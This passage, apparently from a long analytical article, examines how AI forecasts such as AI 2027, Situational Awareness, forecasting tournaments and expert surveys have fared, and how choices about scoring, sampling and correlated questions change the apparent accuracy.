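This is a bad result, but it covers only a few months, and a forecast of "no change" is hard to beat over so short a period. The scenario did better on revenue over a longer period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, so the scenario was $27 billion too low. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $20 billion, and a naive forecast that no company would exceed that by September would have been $45 billion too low. The scenario's skill score is 1 − 27²/45² = 0.64, even though the naive forecast has the advantage of a revenue figure from eight months after the scenario came out.

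The same check works for predictions in words. The scenario describes companies training AI to follow a written specification of how it should behave. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that this was an easy prediction because companies were already doing it when the scenario was published. A forecast of no change would have matched it. Predictions of change are more informative. The group expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals at the end of 2025 and found a gap of two months at most. It also expected China to merge its AI projects into a single national effort by mid-2026, and saw no sign that this had happened.

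### A fast scenario and its authors' medians

*AI 2027* is set in 2027 because Kokotajlo and colleagues thought that was the most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive. Their median dates were later because the range of possible dates extends far into the future. They explained this in a note added in November 2025, but it was not an after-the-fact excuse. On the day the scenario was published, co-author Scott Alexander had already suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

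Grading the group's beliefs therefore requires a different standard from grading the story. The scenario has AI outperforming the best programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland, one of its authors, had a median of 2030, or about 63 months after publication, counting to mid-2030. If progress were steady, his median would imply 23/63, or 37%, of the scenario's pace. A measured pace of 65% is slower than the scenario but much faster than Lifland expected.

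The scenario also gives no probabilities for most of its events, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. Readers can tell that it predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, but not whether the group was overconfident.

### Several scores from one table

An independent tracker of *AI 2027* covers 53 predictions, many of them qualitative. In 2026, its creator published these results:

| Status | Predictions |
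|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

Without changing a single verdict, someone could report any of the following as the scenario's accuracy:

| What counts as a success | Which predictions count | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | All 53 | 26% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | All 53 | 51% |
| Confirmed, ahead or on track | The 44 that are testable | 61% |
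| Confirmed or ahead | The 21 that are confirmed, ahead or behind | 81% |

Each score has a reasonable defence. The lowest gives credit only for what has definitely happened. Leaving out untestable predictions is fair because nobody can yet know whether they are right. The highest score sounds rigorous because it leaves out every verdict that depends on guessing how things will develop, but this removes 23 predictions that are on track or emerging, some of which will probably fail. The creator's summary used 51%.

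Given the table, the final score could be anywhere from 26%, if none of the unconfirmed predictions come true, to 92% (49 out of 53), if every prediction that isn't behind does.

The list of statuses favours the scenario because it has no entry for a failed prediction, so one whose deadline passed long ago can stay marked "behind" forever. The score also depends on how the grader divides the text into predictions. A scenario with one true sentence and one false one scores 50%, but if the true sentence mentions three abilities and the grader counts each separately, the score rises to 75%.

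The tracker's creator also noticed that predictions about security risks were coming true earlier than those about capabilities. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, about a year before AI does this in the scenario. The pattern may be real, but anyone can sort 53 predictions by topic in many ways, and some topic will always look early. The security predictions that are still open would be a better test.

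### Graders of *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and predicted enormous investment in computing power and a race between the United States and China.

The essay's graders have looked at different parts of it and disagreed about what it got most wrong. An audit after one year checked the arithmetic on computing power and algorithms and found the predicted rate roughly supported, with individual models as much as three times above or below the trend. In March 2026, another grader called revenue the clearest miss, because the essay had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the highest estimate was then $60 billion. After two years, a third grader said the clearest miss was the prediction that freely downloadable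 models would fade, estimating that the best Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the leading American systems.

The March verdict on revenue came too early. The grader softened the wording after a commenter objected that the deadline had not arrived and that an error of less than a factor of two was not so bad. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion by July. The prediction came true almost exactly on time if it was about the industry, but it failed if it was about a single company, since Anthropic was at about $65 billion two months later.

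The verdict on downloadable models also depends on how one reads the essay. The best systems are still proprietary, so a narrow version of the prediction is correct. The grader judged the broader version, which is how a careful reader would have understood the essay in 2024, and argued that the essay's policy advice depended on it. A commenter thought this too severe. The grader then said the verdict would change if the gap exceeded 18 months for two generations of models in a row. Few scorecards include such a rule, and it makes later revisions much easier to trust.

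The two-year scorecard lists three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The share on track is 75% of the four predictions with a verdict, or 38% of all eight. Only the wrong prediction has a final verdict, so a strict grader could also report 0%.

Agreement between these graders would be weaker evidence than it seems, because two of them used Claude to gather and assess much of the material. If Claude overlooked a source or misread a passage, both scorecards could contain the same mistake.

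### Longer records

Forecasters who publish predictions every year leave less room for selecting only the ones that came true. Each edition of the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and its team grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The team never edits the wording after publication, and it gives a reason for each verdict.

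The report publishes two success rates, 48% for full hits only and 57% with half credit for partial ones. Other treatments are possible, and the choice affects the trend as well as the total:

| Treatment of partial hits | All 69 | Made in 2024 | Made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As misses | 48% | 50% | 20% |
| Half credit | 57% | 60% | 45% |
| Left out | 59% | 63% | 40% |
| As hits | 67% | 70% | 70% |

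The team's forecasting accuracy fell sharply in the latest year if partial hits count as misses, but did not change if they count as hits. A forecast is a partial hit if, for example, it got the size of an event wrong or predicted the right trend but named the wrong company. The team grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat the verdicts "with appropriate suspicion".

We can't interpret a 48% success rate without knowing how likely the events were. The team argues that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark because it mostly predicted unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. If a well-informed outsider would have given each prediction a 20% chance, we would expect about 14 full hits, and the team's 33 would be outstanding. At 60% each, we would expect about 41, so 33 would be poor. The report gives no probabilities, so readers have to estimate them after seeing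 the results, when hindsight bias tends to make the successful predictions look obvious.

Many of the predictions graded as misses came true after their deadlines. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It graded this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The team defends its strict grading on the grounds that a forecaster who gets credit for predictions that come true late could never be marked wrong.

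A forecaster's success rate can depend heavily on who grades the predictions. In 2010, the inventor Ray Kurzweil graded 147 predictions for 2009 that he had made a decade earlier. He marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct, for a success rate of 86%. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, later asked volunteers to assess a list of Kurzweil's predictions for the same year, and about 42% of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true". When Armstrong did the same for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the figure was about 24%.

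Armstrong divided the text into more statements, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points. Some of the gap probably comes from predictions about how common a technology would be. If a device existed in 2009 but hardly anyone used it, a sympathetic grader could call the prediction essentially correct and a strict one could call it false. Armstrong's volunteers also had less at stake, and several people's verdicts are harder to bias than one person's. Even so, about two in five is a respectable result for detailed predictions made ten years ahead, and it would look better compared with a forecast that nothing would change.

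### Loud claims and typical forecasts

AI Forecast Ledger grades what it calls the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By early September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 predictions on its list, with one hit and four misses. The misses were Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. A reader could easily conclude from these results that people overestimate AI.

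Todd reached the opposite conclusion in October, after comparing forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Most people had expected AI to advance more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed that by July. Todd had forecast a top score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score was 94% by September. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, and they did so only slightly.

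Both can be right, because they sampled different forecasts. Suppose 100 people predict when AI will pass a certain test, and it does so after 24 months. Five expected it within a year, 15 expected it in the second year but before month 24, and 80 expected it later. Newspapers quote only the first five, so after one year a tally of quoted forecasts shows five misses and no hits. Once the AI passes the test, a tally of all 100 shows that 80% of the forecasters expected it too late.

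The order in which forecasts come due makes this worse. After the first year of the example, only the five boldest forecasts can be graded, and the cautious ones are still open. The ledger lists Yann LeCun's view that human-level AI is about a decade away as pending, and it will stay pending for years unless such AI arrives early. A young ledger will therefore contain too many failed predictions of rapid progress, even if its editors choose claims fairly.

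The list of forecasts can also change. In August, AI Forecast Ledger had 12 forecasts, including a pending one about AI agents earning revenue. By September, that forecast had disappeared. The success rate stayed at one in five, but removing pending forecasts would distort later scores if the editors tended to remove the ones that were going badly or well.

The ledger's one hit shows that a forecast can be counted as a hit without being very accurate. The ledger credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had bet against Paul Christiano, with predicting that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky had given this a probability of "at least 16%", and Christiano about 8%. Taken at face value, those numbers give Brier scores of 0.71 and 0.85, where lower is better. Yudkowsky was closer, but a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

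Selection can also favour successful forecasters. When Alexander introduced *AI 2027*, he wrote of Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, "He got it all right", then listed exceptions, such as a wave of AI propaganda that did not appear. That record is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously, but readers heard about it because it turned out well, and nobody has a list of everyone who wrote a five-year scenario in 2021.

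Todd's conclusion also depends on its sample. The 18 months include the rapid progress of 2026, and forecasts for 2025 alone look more mixed. One forecaster, who registered predictions for 2025 and later graded them for Planned Obsolescence, had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue.

Todd suggests that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Amodei's prediction about code fits this rule at Anthropic, where AI's share of code passed 90% about 18 months later. But Todd based the rule on forecasts whose results were already known, so it still needs to be tested on the leaders' current predictions.

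## Forecasting tournaments and surveys with fixed questions

In a forecasting tournament, the organiser decides which predictions to count and how to weight them before anyone answers, whereas the graders of *AI 2027* made those decisions when they already knew the results. Everyone gets the same questions, deadlines, resolution criteria and scoring rule, so a tournament works like pre-registration for all entrants at once. Cautious answers are graded on the same day as bold ones, which avoids the sampling problem that made Todd's comparison of forecasters conflict with a ledger of famous claims.

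The organiser still chooses what to ask, and entrants can leave. Suppose 100 people enter a tournament on AI and half expect fast progress. If 40 of the others drop out, the median answer will shift towards fast progress without anyone changing their mind.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts and asked them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some questions were due within two years and others in 2100. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

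The institute could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, so for questions due after 2030 it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting what the other participants will forecast.

By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI questions:

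| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too cautious, and the superforecasters were more cautious than the experts on every question. On the Olympiad question, the experts had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

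On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic and the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost about $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. But that result depends on the mix of topics, and the experts could have been more accurate in a tournament with more questions on AI and fewer on climate.

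Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two naive benchmarks, "no change" and "the trend continues". The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but none that they beat "the trend continues".

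The experts who finished were also an unusual group. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median therefore reflects the beliefs of this group, which may not be typical of their fields.

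### The AI 2025 survey

People who follow AI closely did much better on benchmarks. The website AI Digest asked 421 of them to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results:

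| Question | Value near the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
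| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median beat a forecast of no change on every question except the last. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median missed by 7 points and the no-change forecast by 9. The statistical curves of Pimpale and colleagues had nearly the same errors on two benchmarks, giving 87% for SWE-bench Verified and 66% for Cybench. People and curves agreed closely but were both wrong, presumably because both were extrapolating from the same recent scores.

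The almost perfect FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because it combined answers given before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model. The announcement came while the survey was open and raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that later entries were generally more bullish. According to Epoch AI, the median before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was around 10% too high. If more of the same people had answered in the first week, the combined forecast would have been too low.

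Respondents underestimated revenue the most, by nearly a factor of two. Part of the error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple, and tripling even the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

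Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, from its framework, so AI Digest voided that question. The median there was 40%, and counting it as a "no" would have improved the average to 0.23.

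Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. About 77% of the 906 ranges did contain it, which is close to 80%, but they all covered the same seven questions, so they are not 906 independent tests of calibration. On revenue, only 111 of the 421 participants gave a valid range, and 58% of those ranges contained the answer. The number of people answering each question also fell, from 380 for RE-Bench to 317 for revenue, so the revenue median comes from a somewhat different group.

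### Two biological forecasts that missed in opposite directions

Some surveys ask how a risk would change if AI reached a certain level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* put such questions to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about fixing failed experiments.

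Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025.

The two risk estimates fit that mistaken expectation. Let p be the chance that AI passes the test in time, and q the risk if it doesn't. Then

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × q

Since q can't be negative, p can't be more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Medians taken across many people may not satisfy this equation exactly, but the equation shows how an overall risk estimate can be low because the forecaster thinks a capability is far away. Once the capability arrives, the 1.5% estimate applies. Only the forecast of when the capability would arrive has been tested. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, the likelihood ratio between 0.3% and 1.5% will be 0.997/0.985, or about 1.01.

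It would be easy to conclude that biology forecasts should assume faster progress. The laboratory trial run by Active Site shows why that could go wrong. Before the results came out, Parry and colleagues asked forecasters what share of novices would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
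| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group overestimated both the novices and the AI systems, and the virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Answering written questions about experiments and carrying them out are different skills, so a forecaster who had learned from the virology test to expect more from AI would have predicted the trial's results less accurately.

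The trial barely changed the forecasters' views of the danger. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median estimated chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Expert dates for AI milestones

The longest-running expert surveys ask when AI will reach particular milestones. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. About seven years later, Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* and at first found them "just right". The experts had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and in Alexander's judgement it did. The only miss outside their 90% range was the video game *Angry Birds*, where AI still hadn't beaten the best human players.

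This verdict covered only about half the milestones, because the rest were not yet due. One of those not yet due was proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The median expert expected this in 2066, but AI had done it by 2026.

A more basic problem is that the experts may not have had settled views to grade. Grace asked about human-level AI in two ways. The median answer was 2061 when the question was about machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when it was about every *occupation*. Grace regarded these as two wordings of the same question, yet the answers were 77 years apart.

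The milestones had the same weakness. The experts gave AI a 50% chance of classifying images in a certain way by 2020 when asked for a year, but by 2026 when asked for a probability. Alexander judged that it happened in 2021, so the experts were a year too early by the first answer and five years too late by the second. He used the answers given as years. If the probability wording had made the other dates later by a similar amount, using those answers would have removed the even split between early and late forecasts and made the experts look consistently too cautious.

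Alexander points out these inconsistencies himself, and they fit the results of Grace's 2022 repeat of the survey. Nine milestones came earlier than the new median dates, eight of them outside the experts' 90% ranges, and none came later. Several of the nine had already happened before the survey, including a 2019 poker victory that the experts expected in 2027. Respondents may have suspected a trick in the questions about milestones already reached, but they did no better on five that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected those five to take between four and ten years.

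Alexander suggests that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as six years for something hard but possible, whatever year it is. If the event happens in 2023, a forecast of "in six years" looks prescient if it was made in 2016, but not if it was made in 2022. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved three years later, half as much as if everyone had repeated the same delay. The good results from 2016 may therefore be partly due to the year in which Grace happened to ask.

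Surveying the same people repeatedly makes it easier to tell whether forecasts shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. Among the 264 respondents who had also answered in 2025, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected in 2025.

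The panel also gave dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every such occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median participant put the chance of that at 80%. An expert who answered 2050 and 80% would therefore see only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The question resolves when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists, so the answer will depend on who is still on the panel.

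In a shorter-term forecast from the same survey, experts expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every seven months gives the same figure, while doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already close to the year-end forecast.

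### Why ten AI questions are not ten tests

A forecaster who does well on ten AI questions may have been right about only one thing, such as the overall pace of progress. If companies find a better way to train models, scores on programming, mathematics and computer use will rise together, and anyone who expected faster progress will do well on questions about all three. Epoch AI notes that results on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are closely correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying capability.

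Suppose a forecaster's errors on n questions all have the same variance s², and each pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the average error is

s² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With independent questions, it would be s²/n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For ten questions with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2. A hundred questions would give 1.98. If the correlation were only 0.1, ten questions would give 5.3.

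The four AI results from the persuasion tournament show how much correlation between questions can matter. Dividing the experts' probability of each result by the superforecasters' gives ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the questions were independent, we could multiply these ratios and conclude that the results favoured the experts' view of AI by 65 to 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the four questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, and a rough adjustment reduces the ratio to about 5 to 1. That still favours the experts' view, but it needn't persuade a reader who began strongly on the other side.

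The correlation of 0.5 is an illustration, and nobody has enough data to measure the real figure well. The real figure also depends on what the grader wants to know. Faulty questions in a benchmark hurt everyone's score, so their effect partly cancels out when two forecasters are compared, unless one bets on fast progress everywhere and the other on slow progress everywhere. Asking about different years and subjects helps more than adding another benchmark. For example, the persuasion tournament's climate questions exposed the opposite error.

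### From benchmark scores to the risk of catastrophe

Many people care about these track records because they want to know whose estimate of catastrophe to believe. In the persuasion tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Nobody can score either forecast now, so people may be inclined to trust whichever group has done better on questions that have already resolved.

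A forecaster's track record deserves some weight. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, so their results were not just luck. Habits such as checking how often similar events have happened should also help with unfamiliar questions. The speed of AI progress directly affects the risk, because a system can't cause a catastrophe before it is built. A forecaster who badly underestimates progress will probably underestimate the risk over the next few decades, even if they are careful about everything else.

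After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, which allows a rough check on that last argument. Superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction risk from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' median therefore went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. Most of the disagreement was about what such systems would do, or what people would do with them, which benchmark forecasts do not test.

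The direct evidence is also discouraging. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found every correlation close to zero. In the later biology survey, the participants who forecast the laboratory trial most accurately gave a 0.18% chance of a major outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all participants. That difference is small, given that the middle half of all answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

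A correlation near zero doesn't prove that accuracy is irrelevant, because scores on a few dozen related questions depend heavily on luck. If only a quarter of the variation in those scores reflected skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would appear as about 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it about half the time. The result does rule out a strong, easily measured link, which someone would need to pick the right risk estimate from a leaderboard.

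Near-term questions can't show which side is right if both sides answer them the same way. In the tournament, the people most and least worried about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts only for the long run. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when results are unlikely to prove them wrong. But someone who thinks the danger begins only once AI surpasses people would give the same pattern of answers without any bias.

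Reciprocal scoring was meant to help with this, and participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower risk estimates. However, the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, many of whom had spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so it doesn't show that they are better at predicting what will happen. The choice of track record also matters. A commenter on the institute's announcement named several forecasters and groups with excellent recent results who put the risk from AI higher than the typical superforecaster does.

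Forecasts of very small probabilities are also uncertain because they can depend on the answer format. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in a million") instead of a percentage, their answers were about a million times lower. One of its employees expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities, but the commenters knew of no test of this. A forecaster can be well calibrated between 10% and 90%, where most benchmark questions lie, and still be unable to reliably distinguish 0.4% from 3%.

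A better approach is to look for near-term questions on which the two sides disagree. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, some of whom put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and others at 0.12%. The participants worked together to find questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used interviews with 24 experts and superforecasters to write 75 questions with the same aim. If the worried group gives an event a 60% chance and the sceptics give it 20%, its occurrence favours the worried group by three to one, whereas questions on which the groups agree favour neither, however many are asked.

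The persuasion tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one. Another is whether AI will have killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Experts gave this a 0.35% chance and superforecasters 0.01%, so a no would favour the superforecasters by only 1.003 to one.
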